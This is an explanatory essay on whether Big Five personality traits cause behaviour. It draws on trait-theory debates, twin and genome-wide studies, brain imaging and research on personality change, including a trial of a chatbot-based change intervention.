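Even a well-supported link among 500 students may not hold within any one of them. To test the theory on Alice, researchers would have to question her repeatedly and see whether a change in one behaviour tends to come before a change in another. Ten behaviours could have 100 effects on one another from one day to the next, including each behaviour's effect on itself, and 45 links within a day. After 100 days of answers, an estimate of .2 for one link would be compatible with a true value anywhere from almost 0 to about .4.

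Researchers can estimate the links more precisely by pooling data from many people, but this works best if the links are the same for everyone. Network theory gives reason to doubt that, since it allows the links to differ between people. Narrowing the margin on Alice's link to about .1 would take roughly 350 days of her own answers. In that time she might change jobs or lose touch with her friends, and some of the links could change too.

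## Do broad traits explain behaviour, or do their parts and processes?

Questioning Alice every day for a year might eventually show why she talks to strangers, but most people would simply say that she is extraverted. Whether that explains anything depends on how they know she is extraverted. Suppose Ruth, a senior nurse, orders a junior doctor to put down his phone, and a colleague says she did so because she is dominant. If he calls her dominant only because she often gives orders, his explanation is circular.

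Boag (2011), in *Explanation in personality psychology*, traces this mistake back at least to medieval philosophers, who attributed the heartbeat to a "pulsific faculty", which was just a name for whatever makes hearts beat. Boag uses the psychologist J. R. Maze's term "verbal magic" for naming a kind of event and then treating the name as its cause. The danger, as B. F. Skinner warned, is that people think they have found the cause and stop looking.

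In their 1995 reply to the objection, Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who wrote one of the main Big Five questionnaires, agreed that a summary of conduct cannot explain the same conduct, but said that by "trait" they meant an underlying tendency that produces it. Boag answers that a tendency is always a tendency to do something, so nobody can describe Ruth's tendency without mentioning the orders again. He thinks a cause must have properties that we can describe without mentioning its effect. The molecular structure of glass meets this requirement, since a chemist can describe it without mentioning breaking, but the brittleness of glass does not.

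McCrae and Costa also argued that a trait has "surplus meaning". Someone who knows that Ruth is dominant can predict how she will behave on a committee that has not met yet. Boag accepts that traits are useful in this way, but a pattern in Ruth's past behaviour can support a prediction without explaining why she behaves that way.

People often infer a cause from its effects before they can describe it, which may make Boag's standard look too strict. Doctors could rightly suspect that an infection caused a disease before anyone had seen the germ, but they expected the germ to have properties of its own that somebody might one day discover. McCrae and Costa wrote that traits are neither biological mechanisms nor ordinary beliefs and desires, and that we can only infer them from behaviour and experience. Boag objects that their account leaves nothing to discover.

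### Evidence from outside the behaviour

Boag cites Hans Eysenck's theory as one that avoids this circularity. Eysenck attributed extraversion to a cortex, the brain's outer layer, that is hard to arouse. Researchers can measure arousal without observing extraverted behaviour, so the theory could turn out to be wrong. In *Beware of Indirect Effects*, Baumert, Schmitt and Blum (2016) suggest giving people a stimulant that raises arousal. If Eysenck was right, this should make them less extraverted for a while, and researchers could check whether they talk less and push others around less. Boag adds that in a theory like this the biology explains the behaviour, and "extraversion" is still only a name for it.

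The independent evidence can come from outside the brain. Mõttus, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *Descriptive, predictive and explanatory personality research*, point out that physically formidable people tend to be more dominant, and that taller people tend to be more formidable. Height can be measured without observing dominant behaviour, so "People defer to her because she is tall and strong, and she has got used to it" is not circular, though it may be false of Ruth. They also note that less dominant people may not bother to build up their muscles, so strength could be partly an effect of dominance. Height is better evidence, because adults can't train themselves to be taller.

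### Two questions about eating

Psychologists often report that a broad trait predicts something important, such as income or a long life, and many treat the trait as a cause. In *Towards more rigorous personality trait-outcome research*, the psychologist René Mõttus (2016) explains what we should find if they are right. If a single trait produces both the questionnaire answers and the outcome, every item should correlate with the outcome roughly in proportion to its loading on the trait. Suppose conscientiousness correlates at .25 with income, and the item "I am self-disciplined" has a loading of .50. The item should then correlate with income at no more than .25 × .50, or .125. If it correlates at .25 instead, income probably has more to do with self-discipline than with conscientiousness as a whole.

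Mõttus found that researchers rarely report results for single items, but some who did found that only a few items accounted for a broader trait's link to an outcome. In a 2009 study by Terracciano and colleagues, people who scored high on impulsiveness, a facet of neuroticism, tended to weigh more for their height. The link came from only two of the facet's items, both about overeating. In a large sample of Britons aged 60 to 90, less extraverted people were frailer, but this was entirely due to two items about being active and lively. The researchers measured personality and frailty at the same time, so frailty may have made people less active.

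Psychologists call such narrow characteristics nuances. Mõttus does not claim that they account for every link between personality and life outcomes. When Vainik and colleagues compared assertiveness and orderliness with body weight, the links held across all the items of each facet. But these facets belong to different broad traits, so the result does not support a general effect of extraversion or conscientiousness.

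A reliable total score does not answer the objection. Mõttus notes that items measuring the same Big Five trait typically correlate at only about .10 to .20. The total score from 48 such items still has a reliability of .84 to .92, because combining many items averages out much of the noise in each one. Buss and Craik's panels were reliable for the same reason, although any two judges barely agreed.

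Explanations in terms of nuances can be trivial, as when overeating is used to explain why some people are overweight. Mõttus accepts this, but prefers an obvious finding about overeating to an unsupported claim about neuroticism.

### Can a sum of habits be a cause?

Baumert, Schmitt and Blum think Mõttus's test can miss a real cause. In their invented example, extraversion makes people more sociable, which helps them find a partner, and more dominant, which drives partners away. If extraversion raises each facet by .5 of a standard deviation, and the facets then change the chance of being married by .4 in opposite directions, the two effects are .5 × .4 = .20 and .5 × −.4 = −.20, which cancel out. Sociable people would be married more often and dominant people less often, and Mõttus would conclude that extraversion is not involved, although it affects marriage through both facets.

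This is a fair point about what the test can prove. But in their example, making Alice more extraverted would not change her chances of marrying, so to learn why some people marry, we would still have to study sociability and dominance separately.

Van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016) argue in *Composites Can Be Causal Too* that a trait can be a cause even if it is only the sum of its parts. The number of people on a train is just the number of men plus the number of women, yet it determines how long a passenger takes to find a seat. Once we know the total, knowing the number of women doesn't help us predict that time. The number of women does matter separately for other outcomes, such as the number of high heels on the train. A trait score could work like the total if its parts have interchangeable effects. For example, people may become obese because they can't resist cravings or because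 they overeat at meals, and a high total score might have the same effect whichever habit contributes most.

Buss and Craik's claim that traits explain nothing therefore goes too far. The total number of orders Ruth has given may well explain why her staff are tired of her. But it does not explain why she gives orders, because a total cannot explain its own parts. Researchers have to test, for each outcome, whether the parts of a broad trait can replace one another.

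### Describing, predicting and explaining

In 1959 researchers tried to predict which psychiatric patients would relapse after leaving hospital. The best predictor was the thickness of a patient's file. Asendorpf (2016), in *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, uses this case to show that a good predictor can be useless as an explanation. A thick file reflects long and complicated troubles but does not show what they are, and making it thinner would not help the patient. He thinks conscientiousness predicts a long life in a similar way, because it lumps together many habits that affect health by different routes.

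Mõttus and colleagues proposed in 2020 that personality researchers should treat description, prediction and explanation as separate aims that need different methods. Descriptions should be as detailed as possible, because other researchers can add up item results later but can't recover them from a total. Predictions should be accurate for people whose data the researchers didn't use to build the model, even if nobody can make sense of the model. A causal explanation has to identify something that, if changed, would change the outcome.

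They illustrate the difference between description and prediction with attempts to guess people's ages from their questionnaire answers:

| What the model used | Correlation between predicted and real age |
|---|---|
| Big Five scores | .28 |
| 30 facet scores | .44 |
| 120 items | .54 |
| 300 items | .65 |

When the researchers removed the half of the 300 items that predicted age best, the correlation was still .41, so many narrow characteristics each carried a little information about age. Even within one facet, some of these characteristics were related to age in opposite directions. Older people were more likely to say that they take charge of situations but less likely to say that they make others do things, although both items measure assertiveness. The items predict age but do not explain it, since taking charge does not make people older.

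Mõttus and colleagues also suggest why broad traits may be hard to explain. They simulated a trait with only five parts, each of which could be low, medium or high. Among simulated people whose total was almost exactly average, only about 7 percent were medium on all five parts. The others reached that total through many different combinations, so there may be no single explanation for why people are average on a trait.

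The 16 co-authors could not agree on what follows. Some think broad differences between people have too many small, entangled causes for researchers to isolate, and that the best explanation will be a coherent account of general principles that fits many descriptive findings. Others expect researchers to find specific causes if they start from what happens within a person in a particular situation, and accept that the answers may differ from person to person. Dominance offers the second group some support, because researchers found a plausible cause once they asked about something as specific as physical strength.

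### Theories that look for the process

Fleeson and Jayawickreme's whole trait theory uses social-cognitive processes, such as how a person interprets a situation and which goals they pursue in it, to explain why each person's behaviour varies around a steady average. For example, Alice starts talking in a queue because she wants company and sees the queue as a chance for it. Baumert, Schmitt and Blum suggest testing this kind of explanation by training people to associate social situations with outgoing responses and seeing whether they then talk more. It would count against the theory if people's goals and interpretations changed a great deal while their behaviour stayed the same. If talking and taking charge turned out to depend on unrelated goals, the theory could still hold, but "extraversion" would then cover several causes.

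Colin DeYoung's *Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (2015) gives broad traits a more substantial role. Cybernetics studies systems that use feedback to pursue goals, as a thermostat does. DeYoung treats a person as a system that adopts a goal, chooses an action, carries it out, interprets the result and compares it with the goal. Everyone does this, but people differ in how these processes work. The prospect of a reward attracts extraverted people more strongly, threats and uncertainty set off stronger defences in neurotic people, and conscientious people are better at protecting distant goals from distraction. In a definition that Mõttus quotes, DeYoung says that a trait corresponds to "the typical functional level of the underlying psychological processes" behind the relevant feelings and acts.

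A single setting, such as responsiveness to rewards, should affect many kinds of conduct. If something made Alice more responsive to rewards, she should become more talkative, assertive and energetic. If only her talkativeness increased, responsiveness to rewards would cause something narrower than extraversion. DeYoung's theory also has to meet Boag's standard. A psychologist who measured Alice's responsiveness to rewards by counting the parties she goes to would again be reasoning in a circle. A better measure would be how quickly she learns which of two buttons pays out more money, because this involves no company or conversation.

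Functionalist accounts, such as that of Wood, Gardner and Harms (2015), hold that acts go together because they serve the same ends, without assuming a common setting. Mõttus illustrates this with conscientiousness. Someone who decides to look after her health may exercise, watch her diet and check for cars before she crosses the road. She may also make the bed, which does nothing for her health but pleases her partner, as her dieting does. Among people like her, bed-making will correlate with exercise, and even with care at the roadside, although no single purpose explains all these habits.

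If her partner moved out and she had made the bed only to please him, we would expect her to stop making it but keep exercising for her health. If a general tendency to be conscientious were behind both habits, both should continue. More generally, if functionalists are right, acts should not go together among people who have the same goals, expectations and skills. If tidy people were more punctual than untidy people who had just as much to gain from being on time, something other than shared purposes would have to connect the two habits.

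The 2025 chapter on personality disorders in Banicki and Zachar's collection also turns from traits to processes, proposing a theory that combines motives, thoughts and feelings. But a motive can be as empty an explanation as a trait. Boag cites Maze's complaint that psychologists can "explain" any common behaviour by a drive to behave that way, with the behaviour as their only evidence for the drive. Saying that Ruth gives orders because she wants to is no better than saying that she is dominant. A more informative explanation would be that she gives them because she fears for her patients, and stops once she trusts the junior doctors to notice an alarm themselves.

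## Are traits grounded in genes and the brain?

Explaining someone's behavior by their extraversion requires evidence of extraversion other than that behavior. Genes are a natural place to look, because a person's DNA doesn't depend on how sociably they have behaved. McCrae and Costa built a theory of personality around this kind of evidence.

Their Five-Factor Theory separates basic tendencies from characteristic adaptations. Basic tendencies are biologically based dispositions, chiefly the Big Five. Characteristic adaptations are the habits, attitudes, skills and relationships that people acquire as their tendencies meet particular circumstances. Alice's extraversion is a basic tendency, while her small talk, her friendships and her job at the hotel reception are adaptations. If she had grown up in a remote fishing village, she would have the same tendency but different adaptations. In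 this theory, parents, jobs and friends shape the adaptations but not the tendencies.

McCrae and Costa argued that several findings are hard to explain if traits are only patterns of behaviour. Identical twins have similar personalities even when they grow up apart. Adults tend to keep their position relative to other people for decades, through marriages, illnesses and changes of job. Questionnaires translated into many languages tend to produce the same five dimensions.

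The argument from similarity across cultures is the weakest of these. According to *Personality Genomics*, researchers working in different languages and cultures find different trait structures, which often deviate substantially from the Big Five. Where the five do recur, a functionalist can attribute this to problems people face everywhere, such as dealing with strangers, rivals and unfinished work. The stability of traits over decades is better evidence, but a network of habits that sustain one another would also be stable.

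### What twin studies measure

Identical twins share all their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins are more alike in a trait, their extra genetic similarity is the likely reason.

Suppose the extraversion scores of identical twins correlate at .46 and those of fraternal twins at .23. The simplest method divides the differences between people into three shares:

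- genes: 2 × (.46 − .23) = .46
- shared environment, meaning whatever makes people raised together alike apart from their genes: 2 × .23 − .46 = 0
- nonshared environment: 1 − .46 = .54

Heritability is the share of variation in a trait that is attributed to genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it by doubling the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins, because the gap reflects only half of the genes that vary between people. The nonshared environment covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including separate friends, accidents and measurement error.

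*Personality Genomics* puts the heritability of personality traits in twin and family studies at about 30 to 60 percent. Vukasović and Bratko's meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people, cited in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, gave about 40 percent, with higher estimates from twin studies than from family or adoption studies. Researchers usually find no effect of the shared environment. For example, *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients* estimated no effect on extraversion, openness or conscientiousness, and its estimates for the other two traits were not clearly different from zero.

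The method has a known flaw. Identical twins are often more than twice as alike as fraternal twins, which should not happen if the effects of genes add up. With correlations of .46 and .18, the formulas give a heritability of .56 and a shared environment of −.10, but a share of the variation cannot be negative. Some genes may have effects only in combinations that identical twins share and fraternal twins rarely do. Or fraternal twins may exaggerate their differences when they fill in questionnaires, or identical twins may exaggerate their similarity.

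Heritability also describes a population. A figure of 46 percent means that genetic differences account for 46 percent of the variance in extraversion among the people studied, not that genes produced 46 percent of Alice's extraversion.

### Nearly every difference is heritable

In 2014 the behaviour geneticists Eric Turkheimer, Erik Pettersson and Erin Horn accepted that personality is heritable but denied that this tells us much about what a trait is. Nearly every psychological difference between people is heritable, including differences that nobody would attribute to a single thing in the head. For instance, identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in whether they get divorced, but genes may affect a marriage through temper, drinking, income or the age at which someone marries.

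Turkheimer and his co-authors therefore proposed a "phenotypic null hypothesis". A phenotype is an observable characteristic, as opposed to the genes behind it. They assumed by default that genetic variance reflects processes psychologists can best describe at the level of behaviour and experience, not a separate mechanism underneath personality. Anyone who claims more for a trait has to show that its genetics has a structure that a mere collection of habits would lack.

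This reply removes most of the force of McCrae and Costa's argument from twins, because even a count of the parties each person attends would be heritable if genes affected anything that leads people to parties. Twin similarity is evidence against the idea that people get their personalities from the way their parents raised them, but that idea is not part of the descriptive view.

Turkheimer (2016), in *Weak Genetic Explanation 20 Years Later*, wrote that the general findings of behaviour genetics had replicated well, while more specific claims about the role of genes had not. In the early search for personality genes, for example, researchers picked a few variants with a plausible biological role, such as one in a gene that regulates the neurotransmitter serotonin, and tested them in small samples. Nearly all the reported links with personality failed to replicate.

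### Do genes act through the trait?

Twin data can also provide a sharper test. If extraversion is a common cause of liking parties, talking to strangers, having friends and speaking up, then the genes and environments that make these four go together should act through extraversion, as in the common pathway model. In the rival independent pathway model, genes and environments act on the four directly, each with its own pattern of effects.

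The four items with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5 can show how the test works. Suppose extraversion is half genetic and half environmental. If it is the only link between the items, half of every correlation must come from genes:

| Pair of items | Correlation | Genetic part | Environmental part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties and strangers | .56 | .28 | .28 |
| Friends and speaking up | .30 | .15 | .15 |

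Researchers estimate the genetic part of the correlation between the two items by correlating one twin's answer to the parties item with the other twin's answer to the strangers item. In this example, the correlation would be .28 in identical twins and .14 in fraternal twins, and doubling the difference gives a genetic part of .28. If genes instead accounted for half of one correlation between items and nine-tenths of another, a single trait could not be passing on all the influences that make the items correlate. The common pathway model still allows items to have genetic influences of their own, since these do not make them correlate.

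Johnson and Krueger (2004) applied models of this kind to adjectives describing each of the Big Five, using 315 identical and 275 fraternal pairs of American twins. They found influences shared by the adjectives in a domain and influences specific to single adjectives. *The big five personality traits* then explicitly tested realism, using a 60-item questionnaire completed by 7,900 Dutch twins. Both the genetic and the environmental parts of the correlations formed five factors, but they did not have the fixed proportions that the common pathway model requires. Data from 807 pairs of American twins led to the same conclusion for three of the five domains, and the independent pathway model also fitted a Norwegian twin sample better.

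So the strict version of realism, in which five inner quantities account for everything their items share, does badly here, as it did in Cramer and colleagues' test. Small deviations may again be part of the reason, and a realist can still add narrower traits.

The environmental part has a structure like that of the genetic part, which is also awkward for Five-Factor Theory. If circumstances don't affect basic tendencies, the environmental part should be mostly noise. McCrae and his co-workers replied in 2001 that some of this structure comes from raters, who assume that certain characteristics belong together. When they corrected for this using other observers' ratings, much of the environmental pattern disappeared, although conscientiousness remained visible.

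### Neuroticism, one question at a time

Geneticists can now test this more directly by measuring DNA. A genome-wide association study checks millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter, to see whether each variant goes with a higher or lower trait score. With so many comparisons, some variants will seem linked to the score by chance, so researchers count an association only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong fewer than five times in 100 million.

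Genetic variants can help decide between a common cause and a network because a person's answers cannot alter the DNA they inherited. Suppose a variant raises extraversion by .02 of a standard deviation. If it acts only through extraversion, it should raise the parties item by .016 and the speaking-up item by .010, in proportion to their loadings. A variant that affects only the parties item must act by another route. The reasoning is the same as in Mõttus's test of whether a trait or one of its items predicts income.

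Nagel, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Item-level analyses reveal genetic heterogeneity in neuroticism*, studied about 380,000 people in Britain who had answered twelve yes-or-no questions on topics such as mood swings, guilt and worry. They calculated the genetic correlations between items, which measure how far the variants associated with one answer are also associated with another. If the same variants influenced two answers in the same proportions, the correlation would be 1. The correlations ranged from .38 to .91 and averaged about .63.

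Items can share a common cause even if their genetic correlations are below 1, since each may have genetic influences of its own. The pattern of the correlations is more informative. Four items about feeling lonely, miserable, moody and fed up formed one cluster, and four about nerves, tension and worry formed another. Genetic correlations averaged .84 within the clusters and .59 between them. A single genetic factor would make all three products in the test equal, but for two typical items from each cluster, the product of the within-cluster correlations is .84 × .84, or .71, while the other two products are each .59 × .59, or .35.

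Nagel and colleagues found 255 regions of the genome associated with the items or their total. Of these, 138 reached the threshold only for individual items and 42 only for the total. These counts slightly exaggerate the difference between the items and the total, because a region that just misses the threshold for the total may still affect it. But the items did sometimes have opposite genetic associations. Some had a positive genetic correlation with body weight and others a negative one, so the total score showed little connection to it.

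*Personality Genomics* describes a study that used a different analysis, testing whether each variant affected the same twelve items in proportion to their links with a general neuroticism factor. Many did, while others affected worry, nervousness and tension but not loneliness or guilt. According to the review, the proportional effects are evidence that genes may act through a broad factor. This is the best genetic evidence for realism so far, but the effects are tiny, and a small departure from proportionality would be easy to miss.

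### A million people's DNA

Turkheimer, Pettersson and Horn wrote in 2014 that it was difficult to point to any success at all from genome-wide studies of personality. Larger samples have since changed that. Gupta, Galimberti and Liu (2024), in *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, combined data on American veterans with earlier results and found these associations in people of European ancestry:

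| Trait | People | Regions found | Share of differences linked to common variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 682,688 | 208 | 7.8% |
| Extraversion | 298,772 | 14 | 5.1% |
| Agreeableness | 252,749 | 3 | 4.1% |
| Conscientiousness | 252,253 | 2 | 4.7% |
| Openness | 237,390 | 7 | 4.7% |

Many more genetic regions have been linked to neuroticism, mainly because more people had answered questions about it. The genetic influences on the five traits also overlap. In the same study, neuroticism and agreeableness had a genetic correlation of −.51, so many variants that go with being anxious also go with being less agreeable.

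In September 2026 a consortium led by Ted Schwaba published the largest genetic study of personality to date. Nature Asia's press release *Genetic variants associated with human personality* (2026) reports that the study pooled 46 groups of participants, up to 1.14 million people, and found 1,260 variants, 824 of them new. Common variants accounted for 7.4 to 10.6 percent of the differences in each trait. Neuroticism again had the largest sample, while the other four traits had roughly 600,000 people each, according to Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*.

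Each genetic variant has a tiny effect. If 10 percent of the differences between people were spread evenly over 5,000 variants, each would account for 0.002 percent, and a study would need about 1.5 million people for a typical variant to reach the significance threshold. This is why the early studies, with a few thousand participants, found nothing.

The gap between 10 percent and the twin figures has several possible explanations. The studies behind the 10 percent figure mostly miss rare variants and combinations of genes, and many use very short questionnaires, whose errors lower the estimate. Michel Nivard, one of the study's authors, told Live Science that the twin figures may also be too high, because twins tend to rate themselves as similar for reasons unrelated to genes.

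The associations between genetic variants and personality traits appear to reflect real effects of DNA. A variant could be linked to a trait only because it is common in a region where people's upbringing or culture encourages that trait. Comparing siblings largely removes this problem, because each child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. Genetic differences between siblings predict Big Five traits about as well as differences between strangers do, according to *Personality Genomics*.

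The genetic effects were also similar across age groups, regions, questionnaires, and ratings by the person or by someone close to them, with an average genetic correlation of .86. Most variants that go with calling oneself anxious therefore also go with seeming anxious to others, so the effects don't just reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Agreeableness was less consistent, at .72 against .90 for the other four traits. The review suggests that cultures may differ in what they regard as disagreeable. If sarcasm counts as rude in one country and friendly in another, the same genes could make someone disagreeable only in the first. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Buss and Craik's claim that the acts a trait word covers depend on the culture.

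Turkheimer's remark that genome-wide studies had no successes is now out of date, but these discoveries fit the rest of his position. A variant near the gene *FOXP2* is associated with four of the Big Five, and variants in *CADM2* with risk-taking, alcohol use and worry. Knowing this helps little in explaining why Alice talks to strangers. If genes influenced conduct by many indirect routes, we would expect thousands of variants with small effects on many characteristics. But those variants could also converge on one mechanism in the brain, and we cannot tell which is the case from their number alone.

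### The brain

Genes can at most be distant causes of what someone does today. A brain injury can change a person's character within a day without altering their genes, so an inner cause of extraversion is more likely to be a feature of the brain. Genetic studies also suggest this, since variants in genes that are active in the brain account for a disproportionate share of the heritability of personality, while those in genes active only in blood, skin or the thyroid account for almost none. But the same would presumably be true of any difference in behaviour, including whether people divorce.

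In 2010 Colin DeYoung, who later proposed the cybernetic theory, and his colleagues scanned the brains of 116 adults. More extraverted people tended to have a larger medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging the value of rewards. More conscientious people had a larger area in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning. Findings like these would meet Boag's demand for a cause that researchers can describe without mentioning the behaviour it is meant to explain.

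Reported links between the Big Five and brain structure have not held up well. In 2020 Avinun and colleagues looked for such links in 1,107 students and found only one, a weak link between conscientiousness and the surface area of part of the temporal lobe. They advised caution even about that.

Small samples are a large part of the problem. In 2022 Marek and colleagues examined brain scans from about 50,000 people. They studied mental ability and mental health, not the Big Five, but their results are a useful guide. Only 1 percent of the correlations between a brain measure and a psychological one were stronger than about .06. With 116 people, a correlation must reach about .18 to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the true correlation is .06, any significant result must be at least three times too large.

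Researchers can also try to predict personality from many brain measurements at once. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* used scans of 884 young adults at rest to measure which parts of their brains were active together. Predictions of openness from these patterns correlated at .24 with people's actual scores. For the other four traits, including extraversion, the predictions were not reliably better than chance.

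Brain imaging has therefore not yet found anything that could be the physical basis of a Big Five trait. But the scans are crude, and responsiveness to reward might depend on brain chemistry or fine wiring that does not affect the size of a region. A realist can still hope that better instruments will find a physical basis.

### What each account makes of the evidence

None of this counts much against the descriptive view. Buss and Craik listed genes among the causes of a dominant person's acts, and the conduct that a trait word summarises can have any number of causes. Their view would look less attractive if someone found a single setting in the brain that changed all the behaviours of one trait together, because the trait word would then have an obvious thing to refer to.

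Realists have more to revise, because the twin results count against the view that five inner causes explain personality on their own. The neuroticism items suggest a layered arrangement, with a broad tendency to distress above narrower tendencies to worry and low mood. This arrangement is still compatible with realism, but the evidence for the broad layer comes mainly from neuroticism. Geneticists have studied few of the specific characteristics that belong to agreeableness and conscientiousness, so similar evidence for those traits may take some time.

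Network theorists expect genes to act on particular components, and the separate clusters for worry and low mood fit that expectation well. They have more trouble explaining variants that affect all twelve items in proportion. Feedback might account for some of them, since a variant that directly affects only party-going would also change the behaviours linked to party-going. In a tightly connected network, a narrow genetic effect can therefore look broad, especially when researchers can barely measure it.

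Genes may also affect personality through a person's surroundings. Schwaba and his colleagues found that people with a genetic profile associated with openness tended to move to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods by midlife, where they may have become more open still. Suppose Alice's genes led her to take the hotel job, and the job made her more outgoing. Her identical twin would probably choose similar work, and a standard twin study would count the effect of the job as genetic.

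## When personality changes, what has changed?

If the hotel job makes Alice more outgoing, psychologists would disagree about what has changed. McCrae and Costa would say that her habits have changed but her basic tendency has not. Other latent-variable realists can accept that the hidden trait has changed, and would then expect everything it causes to change too. A network theorist would expect the change to begin with the small talk she practises at the desk and spread to her other sociable habits. On the descriptive view, the change in her personality is simply the change in her behaviour.

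### Averages and positions

"Personality changes" can mean that a group's average score rises or falls, or that people change places relative to one another. Suppose four people fill in a conscientiousness questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, at the age of 20 and again at 40. Here are two possible outcomes:

| | At 20 | At 40, outcome A | At 40, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Beth | 2 | 3 | 1 |
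| Bob | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Tom | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Correlation with scores at 20 | | 1 | .60 |

In outcome A everyone has become more conscientious and their order is the same. In outcome B the average has not changed, although every person's score has changed by one point. Psychologists call the correlation in the last row rank-order stability.

A group can show both kinds of change at once. Over six years of training, the medical students in *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* became more agreeable by 0.72 of a standard deviation on average, while their average extraversion hardly changed (0.04). Yet the correlation between first-year and sixth-year scores was about the same for both traits (.50 for agreeableness and .55 for extraversion). Many students had evidently become more or less extraverted, and the changes cancelled out in the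 average. Some of this apparent change is measurement error, which lowers the correlation even if nobody changes.

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 longitudinal studies. The correlation between people's trait scores at two times 6.7 years apart was .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of newer data from 178,503 people, also found a rise in early life but little sign of a further rise after 25.

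If the questionnaire has a reliability of .85, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation from .74 to .74 / .85, or about .87. Middle-aged people therefore mostly keep their rank relative to one another over seven years. A realist who thinks the trait is fixed has to explain the remaining changes in rank by something other than a change in the trait.

### From fifteen to ninety

Average trait levels also change with age. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006) combined 92 samples and found that people become more conscientious, more emotionally stable and more socially dominant, especially between 20 and 40. The 2022 meta-analysis, with data on averages from 242,542 people, found slightly less total change over a lifetime but a larger and steadier gain in emotional stability.

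The most recent estimates come from Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*. They used eight long-running surveys in four countries, with 166,971 participants:

| Trait | Change in the average from age 15 to 90, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 |
| Openness | −0.54 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 |

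If scores follow a bell curve, the average 90-year-old is less extraverted than about 78 percent of 15-year-olds. Satisfaction with life fell by 0.51 over the same span, so some traits change as much as things most people consider changeable. When Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, the respondents rated the Big Five as changing less than nearly everything else on the list.

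The longest survey ran for 40 years, so the researchers covered 75 years by joining overlapping stretches of different people's lives, adjusting for year of birth and year of survey. People still answering questionnaires at 90 may also differ from those who are not.

In the 2006 meta-analysis, the difference between two facets of extraversion matters more for the dispute than the size of the changes. Social dominance rose in young adulthood, while social vitality, roughly a person's liveliness in company, rose in adolescence and fell in old age. If extraversion were a single variable causing both, they should have risen and fallen together. A realist can assign each facet its own narrower cause, but then the change was in those causes rather than in extraversion.

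Network theorists can explain the split between dominance and sociability by supposing that work makes people more dominant and that people lose friends in old age, although they did not predict it. The descriptive view allows any pattern, but it implies that "less extraverted" is a poor summary of a woman of 70 who goes out less than she used to but is more willing to take charge.

Five-Factor Theory attributes changes in average scores with age to biological maturation. If maturation were the only cause, events such as a first job should make no difference. *Life events and personality change* pooled 44 studies of 121,187 people and found small but reliable effects, larger for work than for relationships. Graduation, a first job, a new relationship, marriage and divorce had some of the strongest effects. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because people aren't randomly assigned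 to marry, and those who do may already have been changing.

### Drugs and therapy

Trials avoid this problem because researchers decide who receives the treatment. In *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention*, Roberts, Luo and colleagues (2017) collected 207 studies that measured traits during an intervention, mainly clinical treatment. The studies covered 24 weeks on average. The largest change was a fall in neuroticism, followed by a rise in extraversion. Most of the change came early, levelling off after eight to ten weeks, and it persisted in later follow-ups. This is surprisingly fast compared with how slowly traits usually change in adulthood.

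Apparent personality change in patients, however, may only be a change in how they describe themselves. A depressed man may call himself anxious and unsociable because he is depressed, then describe his old self again once he recovers, in which case his traits never changed.

*Personality change during depression treatment* (2009) tested the suspicion with 240 patients, randomly assigning 120 to the antidepressant paroxetine, 60 to a placebo and 60 to cognitive therapy, which teaches people to notice and question gloomy thoughts. Patients on the placebo became much less depressed, by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and their extraversion rose by only 0.08, neither of which was statistically significant. So becoming less depressed did not by itself change their answers much. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, and 3.5 times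 as much in extraversion, as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally.

The placebo comparison lasted only eight weeks, all the personality scores were self-reports, and GlaxoSmithKline, which sold paroxetine, helped fund the trial. Later evidence is mixed. In *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo after the researchers controlled for the psychological symptoms of depression. But *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, a trial of a similar drug in healthy relatives of depressed patients, found no major direct effect on neuroticism. These volunteers already had low to medium neuroticism, so there may have been little to reduce.

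The paroxetine result is about the most favourable one for the view that traits are hidden causes. The patients on the drug were not practising new habits, yet two broad traits changed. The result also fits Five-Factor Theory, because the theory places basic tendencies in biology, which a drug acts on. But the trial reported only total scores, and to support a single inner variable, the answers to separate items would have to shift in proportion to their loadings. A network theorist could equally say that the drug reduced worry and that calmer patients then slept better and saw more of their friends.

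### Setting out to change

Most people who want to be more outgoing are not ill. Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues use the term "personality change interventions" for programmes that help people change their personality to meet goals they endorse. The largest trial, reported in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021), recruited 1,523 people, who chose a trait to raise or lower. For three months they talked daily with a chatbot in a smartphone app, which gave them information, feedback and encouragement. A control group waited a month before starting.

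The coached participants reported more change than the control group. Those who wanted more of a trait gained 0.52 of a standard deviation, and those who wanted less of one lost 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners saw a gain of 0.35 in those who wanted more of a trait and a loss of 0.22 in those who wanted less, but the loss was not statistically significant. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

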